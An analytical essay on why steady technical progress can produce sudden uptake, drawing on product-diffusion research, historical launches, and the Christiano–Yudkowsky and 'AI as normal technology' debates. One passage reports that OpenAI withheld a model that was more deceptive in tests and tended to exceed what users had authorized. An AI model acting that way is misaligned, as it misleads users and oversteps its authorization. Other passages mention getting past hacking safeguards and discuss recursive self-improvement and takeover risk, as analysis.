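The best score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, models released three months apart would differ by 3.75 points. A nine-week delay would add about 2.6 points, making the difference two-thirds larger. A delay as long as the Wrights' years out of public view would add about 42 points, far more than the best score rose between December 2024 and September 2026.

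A delay has this effect only if it is new. If a company holds back every model for nine weeks, the public sees steps of the usual size, each nine weeks late. Smaller releases in between also reduce the step the public sees. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its next-best model was Opus 4.6, but by June the public had Opus 4.8.

How much a model surprises people depends on what they have heard about it as well as on what they can use. Anthropic published results and let a government body test the model, so anyone following the subject knew in April roughly what was coming. People would have no such warning if a company used a model internally and never mentioned it.

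Fable 5 gave the public better programming ability in June without the hacking ability. In Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, it made no progress on hacking tasks. The public could still get the hacking ability suddenly if somebody finds a reliable way past the safeguards or another company releases an equally capable model without them.

OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

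OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The public therefore got its next Astra model two to seven weeks later than planned, too short a delay to make the jump in capability much larger. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable models that autumn. Withholding a finished model widens the gap between what the company has and what the public can use, but a pause in training does not, because it also slows progress inside the company.

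### What defenders did with the time

Restricted access gave defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. But nine weeks was short for work that Anthropic thought might take years. After a flaw is found, somebody must write a fix and every affected organization must install it.

By November the number of fixes had itself become a problem. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Organizations were installing emergency updates within hours, often without full testing. About 100,000 flaws had become public across the industry in 2026, but only 1,363 (1.4%) were known to have been used in attacks. The rise in discoveries therefore does not imply an equal rise in attacks, although some attacks go unnoticed.

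Between 12 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic, several large banks and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). There was little evidence of a common cause, though American officials suspected hurried updates. In NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth warns of cascading failures as organizations rush out fixes for flaws found with AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only the NSA's outage to AI, because the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase a software bug unrelated to any attack.

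It is unclear how much of the surge in fixes came from Mythos, because by November many other AI tools could find flaws, and the public could use some of them. But even a few organizations with such a tool can create work for everyone else, because a flaw they find in Windows or Linux needs fixing on every computer that runs that system.

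## Why steady improvement can produce sudden uptake, and how often it has

Marketing researchers have collected sales records for dozens of products less famous than the aeroplane or the iPhone, including dishwashers, clothes dryers and ballpoint pens. Sales of these products often grew suddenly, but usually years after they were introduced.

### The usual takeoff

A product's sales takeoff is the first year in which its sales growth rises sharply after a slow early phase. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, made the first systematic study of takeoff, using household durables. A fixed percentage threshold would not work for identifying the year, because a product that goes from ten sales to fifty has grown by 400% without taking off. They therefore used a threshold that is high when sales are small and lower when sales are large. They report that it identifies the right year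 for over 90% of the products.

Sales rose by an average of more than 400% at takeoff, though a few products that started from almost nothing can raise such an average considerably. The 16 products introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after introduction, compared with 18 years for those introduced before it. By takeoff, the price of the postwar products had fallen on average to 63% of its original level, and only 1.7% of households owned them. Many of the managers Golder and Tellis spoke to did not know that such a jump in sales was normal, and their forecasts tended to be straight lines.

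*Research on Innovation*, a 2006 review of the field by Hauser, Tellis and Griffin, also put the average time to takeoff at six years. One of the studies behind that figure covered 137 product introductions in 16 European countries and found the same average. But countries differ a good deal. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, which follows 16 products in 31 countries, found that products took off fastest in Japan and Norway, and that the time to takeoff was getting shorter.

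Few people own a product when it first takes off. *Growing, Growing, Gone* (Golder and Tellis, 2004) followed 30 kinds of product beyond that point and found that sales typically grew by 45% a year for eight years, which multiplies them about twentyfold. Sales then fell by 15%, when 34% of the population had the product, and stayed below their peak for five years. Adding the six years before takeoff to the eight years of growth gives about 14 years from introduction to ownership by a third of the population, though this sum is rough because the figures come from different samples.

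### What a sample of successes leaves out

These averages cover only products that took off, so a manager whose product has sold poorly for five years can't conclude from them that it will take off next year. Suppose 100 products sell poorly for five years, ten of them take off in the sixth, and the other 90 disappear. A researcher who studies the ten will report an average wait of six years, but the manager's chance of success is one in ten. Someone at AT&T who relied on the six-year average in 1974 would have kept the Picturephone for another two years.

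The same omission weakens the research on causes. If prices fell before most successful products took off, price cuts may have helped. But prices may also have fallen for products that never took off, and a sample without failures can't show how often that happened.

The successes also vary too much for the average to be a good guide. In *Creating Growth in New Markets*, Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) date the slow introductory period of 30 products sold in the United States, from the sewing machine of 1849 to the optical disc drive of 1984. The period lasted two years for compact disc players and 37 for electric blankets. The median was ten years by their dates, and eight products took more than 20 years. The median is longer than six years partly because the list includes industrial goods and many products from before the war.

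### Cheaper products or more sellers

Golder and Tellis found that takeoff was closely associated with price. Many of their products took off near $1,000, $500 or $100, although shops tend to set prices near round numbers anyway. They acknowledged that causation could run both ways, since a manufacturer that expects to sell more can afford to charge less.

In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) propose a rival explanation, that early sales are low because the first commercial versions are primitive. New firms then enter, the product gets better and more varied, and people who would not have wanted the original at any reasonable price start to buy. In their analysis of 30 innovations, the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than any other factor they tested, including price. *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, in MIT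 Sloan Management Review, reports that the number of competing firms rose before sales did in all 30 markets. Sales of turbojet engines took off even though their price was rising.

The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms may enter a market when they see it is about to grow. The later work by Bayus and colleagues partly addresses this problem by estimating entry and price together. They found that new competitors push prices down, but rapidly falling prices discourage further competitors. They therefore warn firms against cutting prices too quickly in a new market, roughly the opposite of the advice the earlier research on price seemed to support.

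Personal computers show how hard it is to separate the effects of falling prices from those of new firms. According to Bayus and colleagues, prices fell by an average of 20% a year from 1974 to 1982, which would leave them at about a sixth of their original level. Sales stayed low for most of that time, then rose by 291% in 1982 to more than three million. IBM had entered the market the year before, so the timing fits the theory about new firms. But falling prices could also explain the jump, since a steady decline can produce a sudden rise in sales if enough buyers have similar budgets.

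The theory about new firms fits smartphones quite well, because total sales broke from their trend only when many manufacturers were selling Android phones. It fits ChatGPT badly, because ChatGPT had tens of millions of users before Google and Microsoft presented their competing chatbots.

### Many users near the same threshold

The law offices in the opening example nearly all had the same adoption threshold, which made the jump easy to produce. A less convenient assumption is that the quality users require follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the product's quality is $Q$, the share of users who find it good enough is

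$$S = \Phi\left(\frac{Q - 100}{10}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Let quality start at 80 and rise by 5 points a year:

| Year | Quality | Share of users satisfied | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.3% | |
| 2 | 85 | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 90 | 15.9% | 9.2 points |
| 4 | 95 | 30.9% | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 50.0% | 19.1 points |

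The product improves by the same amount every year, but the last improvement adds more than four times as many users as the first, because far more people have requirements between 95 and 100 than between 80 and 85.

This steep climb becomes a jump if the releases are far apart. If the company sells the first version and ships nothing else until quality reaches 100, the public sees 2.3% become 50% at once, even though the engineers have seen four years of ordinary progress.

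How much users differ from each other matters as much as how fast the product improves. If quality rises by $g$ points a year and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the share of satisfied users takes

$$T = \frac{4\sigma}{g}$$

years to go from 2.3% to 97.7%. With the numbers above, that is eight years. If users were four times as alike, with a standard deviation of 2.5, it would take two years. Someone who knows only the product's rate of improvement therefore can't tell whether its uptake will be gradual or abrupt.

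Buyers are likely to have similar requirements when they are all comparing the new product with the same old one. If all the law offices in a city send their dictation to one typing bureau, they will be willing to switch to software at about the same error rate. The requirements of factory owners deciding whether to install electric motors varied much more, depending on whether they were putting up a new building.

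The sales records show that products tend to sell slowly for a long time and then jump, but the bell-curve model does not reproduce this pattern. If people buy the product once and keep it, each year's sales in the model are the gain in the last column. The percentage growth in those sales falls every year, from 108% in the third year to 63% in the fourth and 28% in the fifth.

### People who copy other people

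Another reason for steep growth is that people buy what they see others using. The standard description is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here $F$ is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The coefficient $p$ measures how readily people buy without the influence of earlier buyers, and $q$ measures how strongly earlier buyers influence them. Each remaining buyer buys at a rate of $p + qF$ a year, so each sale slightly raises the others' chance of buying.

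Hauser and colleagues give averages of about 0.03 for $p$ and 0.4 for $q$. At first, 3% of the remaining potential buyers buy each year. The rate rises to 7% once a tenth of the market has bought, and to 23% once half has. Even if the product does not improve, annual sales peak after about six years, at nearly four times their initial level. By then 46% of the market has bought, compared with 16% if there were no imitation.

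The Bass model has trouble with the takeoff too. Differentiating the equation shows that sales grow at a continuous rate of

$$q - p - 2qF$$

which is highest at the very beginning, when $F$ is zero. With the average values it is 0.37, or 45% a year. This is about as fast as Golder and Tellis found sales growing after takeoff, but it is nowhere near fast enough to multiply them fivefold in a year.

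The model also leaves out the long wait before takeoff. If 34% of the population is about half of a product's eventual market, as Golder and Tellis found, then ownership by 1.7% is about 2.5% of that market. A Bass curve with average values reaches that level in about nine months, while the postwar products took six years, though this comparison again combines different samples. Some mismatch is to be expected, because researchers often fit the model only to sales from takeoff onwards.

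That practice limits the model's use for forecasting. Hauser and colleagues explain that a reliable fit requires knowing when sales took off and when they slowed, and by then there is little left to predict. Estimates based on six years of sales can differ greatly from those based on eight. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a textbook chapter, adds that the model assumes the product stays the same, which is untrue of smartphones and chatbots.

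Hauser and colleagues note that an S-shaped adoption curve can come from people influencing each other, or from a falling price that lets people with lower and lower incomes buy. Anyone who credits word of mouth for such a curve after a famous launch therefore needs other evidence.

### What can change for everyone at once

Steady improvement and imitation can explain why growth gets steep. A fivefold jump after years of slow sales suggests that something changed for many buyers at about the same time.

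Uptake may jump when a missing complement arrives, meaning something else the technology needs before it is useful. Suppose 90% of households have a telephone line, 80% have a computer, and 5% have a web browser they know how to install. If these are independent, fewer than 4% of households can use the web. Give everyone a usable browser and the share rises to 72%. The browser gets the credit, but most of the work went into the telephone lines and computers, whose gradual spread had not yet shown up in web use. Pearl Street was the opposite case, because the complements to Edison's lamps arrived one district and one factory at a time. Golder and Tellis noted that they had not tested the role of complementary products, so the evidence for this mechanism comes more from individual histories than from statistics.

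Network effects can slow a product's adoption at first and then speed it up. A fax machine is worth more when more people own one, and a DVD player is worth more when more films are available for it. The first Picturephone customers paid $160 a month to reach at most 37 other sets, so each of those sets had to be worth $4.32 a month to them. With 1,000 other sets, 16 cents each would have been enough. Until a service has enough users, people have little reason to join or stay. Beyond that point, every new subscriber makes it more attractive to the next. However, Hauser and colleagues caution that much of the research on network effects has been theoretical, and they still considered it an open question whether and how such effects influence the spread of new products.

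Visible proof can change many minds on the same day. Suppose one investor gives the Wrights a 10% chance of having told the truth and another gives them 40%. Neither will pay for a machine that he thinks is probably a fraud. Both then watch a flight that would be 50 times as likely if the claims were true as if they were false. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, multiplies each man's odds by 50, raising the first investor's estimate to 85% and the second's to 97%. Both are now potential customers, although the aeroplane has not changed.

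People also take other people's purchases as evidence that a product is good. In an informational cascade, so many people have bought a product that newcomers buy it too, even if their own impression of it is poor. Golder and Tellis used this idea to explain why sales rise and fall so sharply. They found that products with large sales increases at takeoff tended to have large declines at the slowdown, which would happen if some buyers had only been following the crowd. But a rush of early buyers would also leave fewer people to sell to later, so the pattern doesn't prove that cascades were the cause.

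A cheap trial matters most when people are unsure what a product is for. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that a product will be worth $200 to them should pay at most $20 to find out. That person would wait for friends' opinions before buying an iPhone at its launch price of $499. When a trial is free, as it was with ChatGPT, all the doubters can try the product in the same week. Free access alone did not make Meta's BlenderBot popular, though.

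Finally, uptake can be much faster when people already own the necessary equipment. A manufacturer has to build a dishwasher for every new user, who has to pay for it and find room for it. People could open ChatGPT in a browser on a device they already had, so the main physical limit was OpenAI's computing power. Video calls likewise spread on phones and computers that people had bought for other purposes.

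### Why the famous launch is seldom the first version

Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* helps explain why so much improvement goes unnoticed. He observes that first versions are almost always terrible, even those of some celebrated inventions. The first ship to cross the Atlantic using steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

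He thinks this happens because the easiest way to achieve something for the first time is to ignore everything else that would make it useful. The airmen who crossed the Atlantic in 1919 needed range, so they could give up their bomber's ability to carry bombs. Once a first version exists, the neglected improvements are easy to find. The brightness of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years before the laser, and about every six months for more than 15 years afterwards.

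The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the atomic bomb. Its builders were in a hurry and had very little of the necessary material, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa noticed his four patterns in AI Impacts' collection of likely jumps, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

This one does fit most of the cases here, and Agarwal and Bayus start from the same premise. The aeroplane that flew in 1903 was barely controllable, IBM's Simon ran for only an hour, and GPT-3 might answer a question with more questions. In the bell-curve model, a first version like these has a quality of perhaps 70 or 75, so it suits fewer than 1% of users. Most people ignore it or try it once and lose interest, and they are not watching when it improves. The public can therefore miss several years of progress even in a technology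 that, unlike the Wrights' aeroplane, was never hidden.

It also suggests why the Newton did badly, since Apple promoted the first version most heavily. By the time Apple launched the iPhone, other companies had made the early mistakes.

### The cases compared

In the table below, prior development starts with the first usable predecessor that the public or outside customers could have seen or bought. The exceptions are Pearl Street, which starts with the first practical lamp, and the Wrights, which starts with the first powered flight. Other starting points are defensible, such as the first touch screen, which came decades before touch-screen phones.

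| Launch | Prior development | What the launch added | Time to mass use | Did the trend break? | Likeliest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Street, 1882 | 3 years | A working supply of power for one district | 38 years to about a third of American homes | No | None; wires and new buildings came slowly |
| Wright flights, 1908 | Under 5 years | Proof of full control | 31 years to regular Atlantic passenger flights | Patents broke upwards about a year earlier | Visible proof |
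| Picturephone, 1970 | Several years | A video telephone for the customer's desk | Over 30 years, with other equipment | No | None; too few people to call |
| Newton, 1993 | Several years | Handwriting recognition that often failed | Never | No | None; below most users' thresholds |
| Mosaic, 1993 | 2 years | A browser that was easy to install and use | About 5 years to a quarter of Americans | Briefly, by months to 2½ years of growth | A missing complement, then network effects |
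| iPhone, 2007 | 13 years | A good multi-touch design | About 5 years to half of American adults | About 2010, for all smartphones | Visible proof, then new firms and lower prices |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2½ years | Free conversation on a web page | Under 2 years to 45% of working-age Americans, for all generative AI | Yes for individuals, no for firms | Free trial on devices people already had |
| Coding agents, 2025 | Under 3 years | Whole tasks instead of suggested lines | Unclear | Anthropic's revenue ran about 4 months ahead | A reliability threshold |
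| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 3 years of official cyber tests | Finding flaws and finishing long attacks | Not intended | Cyber skill did, general ability barely | Success at many steps in a row |

The cases differ most in how long mass use took. The amount of new equipment that users needed explains this difference much better than the time already spent on development, which was similar for electric light and ChatGPT. Edison had a practical lamp about three years before Pearl Street opened, and OpenAI had GPT-3 about two and a half years before ChatGPT. But ChatGPT required no new equipment, while electricity required power stations, copper under the streets and, for its largest benefits, new factories. The web's early users often had a computer and a telephone line already. Smartphone buyers needed a new phone, but most would have replaced their old one within a few years anyway.

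Mythos Preview doesn't belong on that scale, because its wider effects did not depend on mass use.

Steep growth also coincided with the launch less often than the stories imply. The two clearly coincided for ChatGPT, and probably for Mosaic to a smaller extent. Smartphone sales broke from their trend about three years after the iPhone appeared, and the use of coding agents surged most of a year after Claude Code was launched. In aviation, the rush of newcomers started before the famous flights. One or two clear matches among nine cases is few, given that the cases were chosen largely because they were famous.

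ChatGPT's wait before takeoff looks less exceptional when compared with the products in sales-takeoff research. Counting from when OpenAI first gave developers access to GPT-3, it lasted about two and a half years. By the dates that Bayus and colleagues give, compact disc players took two years and mobile phones took three. ChatGPT stood out for the growth that followed. Generative AI reached 45% of working-age Americans less than two years after the launch, while the products that Golder and Tellis studied typically needed about eight years after takeoff to reach a third of the population.

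## What the precedents imply about the effects of AI

The simplest argument that AI's effects will come in sudden jumps is that steady improvement can push a technology past a threshold beyond which it is worth far more. For example, a boat whose range gradually increases becomes much more useful once it can reach the next island. The size of the jump depends partly on whether anyone anticipated the threshold.

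### Prizes people expect and prizes they don't

AI Impacts replies, with its example of the faster gun, that makers will spend heavily to reach such a line, until the cost absorbs much of the gain. This only works if the makers expect the gain. Edison and Apple did, and both spent heavily before their launches. Neither launch made total use jump, which fits the reply, although the slow spread of wires explains Edison's case at least as well. OpenAI, the clearest counterexample, nearly shelved ChatGPT, and Google had left a similar model unreleased. Neither company expected such a gain, so neither had spent anything close to its value pursuing it. AT&T made the opposite mistake and spent an estimated $500 million pursuing a gain that didn't exist.

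The Wrights were a mixed case. They knew what a controllable aeroplane was worth and asked a million francs for it, but most of their customers and rivals didn't believe it existed. (Famous launches probably exaggerate how often people are caught out, since surprise is part of what makes a launch famous.)

The reply has become more persuasive since 2022. Companies are now searching hard for the next valuable threshold, and they plan to spend trillions of dollars on AI infrastructure, far more than AI currently earns. If they find another opportunity as large as ChatGPT where they are already looking, they will have spent much of its value on the search.

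The reply is also weaker for software than for guns, because each gun has to be made, whereas a company can spread the cost of developing a program over all its users. If it spends $1 billion on a better model and a billion people use it, development costs a dollar per person. Users may therefore see a large jump in value for money even if investors earn only an ordinary return. The effect is smaller for AI than for most software, because every answer uses some computing power.

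AI Impacts also considers a version of the argument in which the threshold is human performance. AI might suddenly become much more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that there is no single threshold, because people differ in skill and machines will overtake them on some tasks long before others. This reply is convincing for the economy as a whole, but less so for an employer with one vacancy who has to choose between a person and a machine.

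### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what comes first

The best-known dispute about whether AI's effects will be gradual is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. They debated the question in a long online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy before much stronger AI arrives. Specifically, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 or 4% he gave as normal. His reasoning resembles the gun argument. If it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world, because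 its owner would have collected six months of enormous profits.

Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. He gives two main reasons why earlier AI systems might not have large effects. One is that having most of the ideas behind an invention often brings very little of the benefit. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and got 10% of its transactions. The other is that institutions block modest improvements. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time.

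He therefore thinks the decisive system could be a "weird prototype" from a neglected corner of the field. Large sums may go into AI in general while hardly anyone funds the approach that turns out to matter. His example is the Wright Flyer, which cost a tiny fraction of what the world was spending on ways to travel.

The Wrights' history supports only part of this. The two bicycle makers did beat much richer competitors, and they had sold no aeroplanes before 1908. But Yudkowsky's claim that they had no earlier prototypes that flew 80% slower makes the Flyer sound more finished than it was. The 1903 machine was itself a bad early version of a useful aeroplane. Making it controllable took two more years, and regular passenger flights across the Atlantic did not begin until 1939. The atomic bomb is a better precedent for a prototype with immediate effects, but it was not a neglected project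 by the end.

The two men also discussed the future of Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released, and their expectations can now be checked. (The coding agent of 2025 reused the name.) Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. They talked about betting on whether revenue would follow a smooth exponential or a jumpier path, but never settled the terms.

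Doubling $10 million five times puts Christiano's upper figure at $320 million a year by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of that year. If only a tenth of that came from coding, the annual rate would be $6.8 billion, more than 20 times Christiano's figure. His growth rate was much too low, but he was closer on the shape of the curve, since Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and got only a few months ahead of that trend. As Christiano complained at the time, Yudkowsky's forecast allowed almost any outcome, so this one is weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky was right.

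Investment is better evidence for Christiano. He described trillions of dollars going into AI research and hardware, largely in the hope of later profits. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The spending plans of 2025 were on that scale, though AI revenue was far below the trillions that Christiano also thought likely by then.

Towards the end of the exchange, Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky didn't really expect a hugely profitable model to come out of nowhere, only a hugely dangerous one. That greatly narrows their disagreement. Sales, users and profits could match Christiano's expectations for years without showing whether Yudkowsky is right about the final step.

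### People fill the gaps until the last one closes

Another reason to expect smooth effects is that people do whatever AI can't. If a branch of science needs 100 kinds of task and AI can do five, people do the other 95. Later AI does 15 and people do 85. The work speeds up, but machines don't take over on any single day.

How smooth this is depends on how badly the slow tasks hold up the fast ones. The formula used above for coding tools works here too. If AI does a share $f$ of the tasks, $A$ times as fast as a person, output is multiplied by

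$$Y = \left[fA^{\rho} + (1-f)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ measures bottlenecks. At −1, the tasks are like steps that one person does in order, and lower values mean that the slowest tasks matter even more. In his model of AI progress, Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy uses −0.5, according to Astral Codex Ten. The value for autocomplete tools was −3. If AI is a thousand times as fast as a person at the tasks it can do, the formula gives:

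| Share of tasks AI does | Output, $\rho = -0.5$ | Output, $\rho = -1$ | Output, $\rho = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 61 times | 9.9 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 586 times | 91 times | 4.6 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

Closing the last 1% of the gap less than doubles output if bottlenecks are mild, but multiplies it by more than 200 if they are severe. Severe bottlenecks that keep AI's effects small for years would therefore also make the final increase in output very abrupt.

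These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If AI does 90% of the tasks and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. In the last column, output would then be about 22 times its original level at 90%, instead of 2.2, and about 450 times at 99%. The final step would only roughly double output. So gap-filling smooths the effects much better when displaced workers can do the remaining work, which former typists couldn't if that work were surgery.

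Christiano thinks that by the time people drop out of a process entirely, they will be adding little to it. Yudkowsky replies that this poorly describes how horses left road transport or how people stopped mattering in the board game Go. Both could be right about different kinds of work.

The last human step in a process may also remain for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. A law may require a doctor's signature, or customers may want to deal with a person. Different processes will lose their last human step at different times, so each might change abruptly while the total effect across thousands of them rises smoothly. AI research is the process most likely to break that pattern, because automating it would speed up the automation of everything else.

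### Critical thresholds and AI takeoff

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop that possibility on the website for their book about the dangers of AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that METR's time horizons have followed a roughly smooth curve, but it doesn't find this reassuring. Its analogy is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of $k$ new ones, a single neutron becomes

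$$N = k^n$$

after $n$ generations. When $k$ is 0.999, almost nothing is left after 10,000 generations. When $k$ is 1.001, there are about 22,000 neutrons and the number is still growing. A little more uranium makes the difference, and the physics of each collision stays the same.

The evidence that intelligence has such a threshold comes mainly from our own species. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and only humans have gone to the Moon. AI Impacts considers this evidence weak. Evolution was not selecting for engineering ability, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when designers aim for useful intelligence from the start. Human success may also be due more to language, which lets people share inventions, than to individual brainpower. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still produced a fairly small change that enabled many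 skills at once, so such changes must exist.

If only size mattered, AI should have shown something similar already. The book's website puts GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That growth amounts to five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the one from chimpanzee brains to human brains. The models became far more useful, but they did not outstrip their makers. However, parameters are not brain cells, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that only size matters. They say nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them. They also say their main argument, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds. A sudden jump would mainly leave less time to react.

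The most plausible cause of sudden effects from AI is the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. Christiano expects this one to be powerful but to build up gradually. Gradual growth could still be fast. If AI systems take 12 months to double in ability, then six, then three, and the doubling time keeps halving, each step builds on the one before, but even an endless series of doublings would fit into two years.

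Davidson's 2023 model gives a similar picture in more detail. He expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. AI far better than people at nearly all mental work would follow one to 12 months later. The three-year estimate is based on what AI could do in principle, before companies have adapted it to particular jobs. The results also depend on many uncertain inputs, and Astral Codex Ten found that the model's "conservative" settings removed the explosive growth.

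One of Davidson's examples shows why AI takeoff is separate from uptake. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that a company trains the first AI of human ability in four months, then uses a tenth of the same computers to run 100 million copies of it, all working on better AI. He assumes that doubling the quality of the software would take one researcher four million years. Shared perfectly among the copies, that work would take about two weeks, though Davidson allows a month, and nobody outside the company would have to buy anything.

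Launches can still affect takeoff by attracting investment. Davidson's model includes a "wakeup", when everyone realizes that AI is important and investment surges. He guessed this would happen around 2034, which already looked far too late when Astral Codex Ten reviewed the model a few months after ChatGPT came out.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to set the pace of AI's economic effects. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls AI a normal technology, but it puts electricity and the internet in the same category, so they aren't predicting that AI will be unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

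Slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide adoption into two stages. In the first, early users experiment, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. In the second, people and organizations adapt, and each person might have software made to order. A launch can speed up the first stage without doing much to speed up the second.

Business software is a good example of the last stage. In a discussion published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, a speaker predicts that developers will work with each client to generate software for a particular company, team or even person. The speaker expects this to take decades and thinks it "has little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement". That claim seems too strong, because better coding agents are what would make custom software cheap enough to consider. But a company would still have to work out what it wanted,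 move its records and retrain its staff.

Much of the evidence so far fits this view. AI use among American firms has risen gradually, and most firms report little or no effect on productivity or jobs. The rapid growth in individual use and in spending on coding agents fits less well, but it doesn't contradict a theory in which adaptation causes the longest delay.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge strange, because one product update is very little evidence about where AI is heading. The same caution applies to launches that impress people.

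Narayanan and Kapoor have not abandoned the framework, but one statement from 2026 comes close to revising it. *At a glance* lists their essay *AGI is not a milestone* with the subtitle "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. This allows an exception that the subtitle seemed to rule out. He still argued that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

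Some critics accept the gradual timetable but object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. It argues that the better question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* similarly objects that "normal" is the wrong word if the gradual path ends with machines that can take over most human work.

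The second objection is substantive. When factories replaced shafts with motors, people still had to run the machines, design the products and manage the business. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence about the years in which AI still leaves work for people to do, but much weaker evidence about what happens once it leaves none.

### Choosing the metric

All of these arguments rely on history, so they are open to the objection that a well-chosen metric and set of dates can make almost any history look smooth or sudden. For example, Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 can accurately be described as an explosion when expressed as an annualized rate, a continuation of rapid growth when compared with a year earlier, or a small deviation when measured in months ahead of trend.

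Narrower metrics usually show bigger jumps. AI Impacts, for example, expects the distance traveled per dollar to change more abruptly for Xootr scooters than for scooters in general, and more abruptly for scooters in general than for all transport.

Christiano's claim that crowded fields progress smoothly has a similar weakness, because whether a field counts as crowded depends on how it is defined. Hardly anyone was working seriously on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many more people were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. If people classify a field as uncrowded only after it produces a surprise, no surprise can disprove the claim.

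Whether a change looks sudden or gradual depends just as much on the timescale, as it did with the disappearance of American horses. If Anyone Builds It notes that AI progress can look like either. AlphaGo shocked the public when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, yet researchers can afterwards draw a graph in which AI methods had been improving all along. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure overall AI progress, and asked Christiano what the vertical axis of such a graph would be.

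This is a good reason to distrust curves people choose after the event, but it doesn't make suddenness purely a matter of taste. Christiano's four-year doubling avoids most of the problem because he named the metric and the period in advance. Another way to avoid it is to compare the speed of a change with the time people need to respond. Nine weeks was a short time to repair the world's software before the public got a model closely related to Mythos Preview, however smooth the chart of AI ability looked. By contrast, a decline in typing jobs over 20 years gives most typists time to retire.

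### How AI differs from the precedents

AI companies can improve a product that people are already using. When OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT, its 1.2 billion weekly users don't have to buy or install anything. Mint's *Growing up agentic* (2026) complains that agent features slipped into browsers, email and office software before anyone could think of opting out. If a new model could do a task that the old one narrowly failed, and 5% of ChatGPT's users needed that task done, 60 million people could start using ChatGPT for it at once.

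An ordinary count of users wouldn't change, because those people were already users. AI Impacts makes this point about operating systems. On the day of an update, the number of people using the newest version rises sharply, while the number using any operating system stays the same. The update changes how capable people's systems are.

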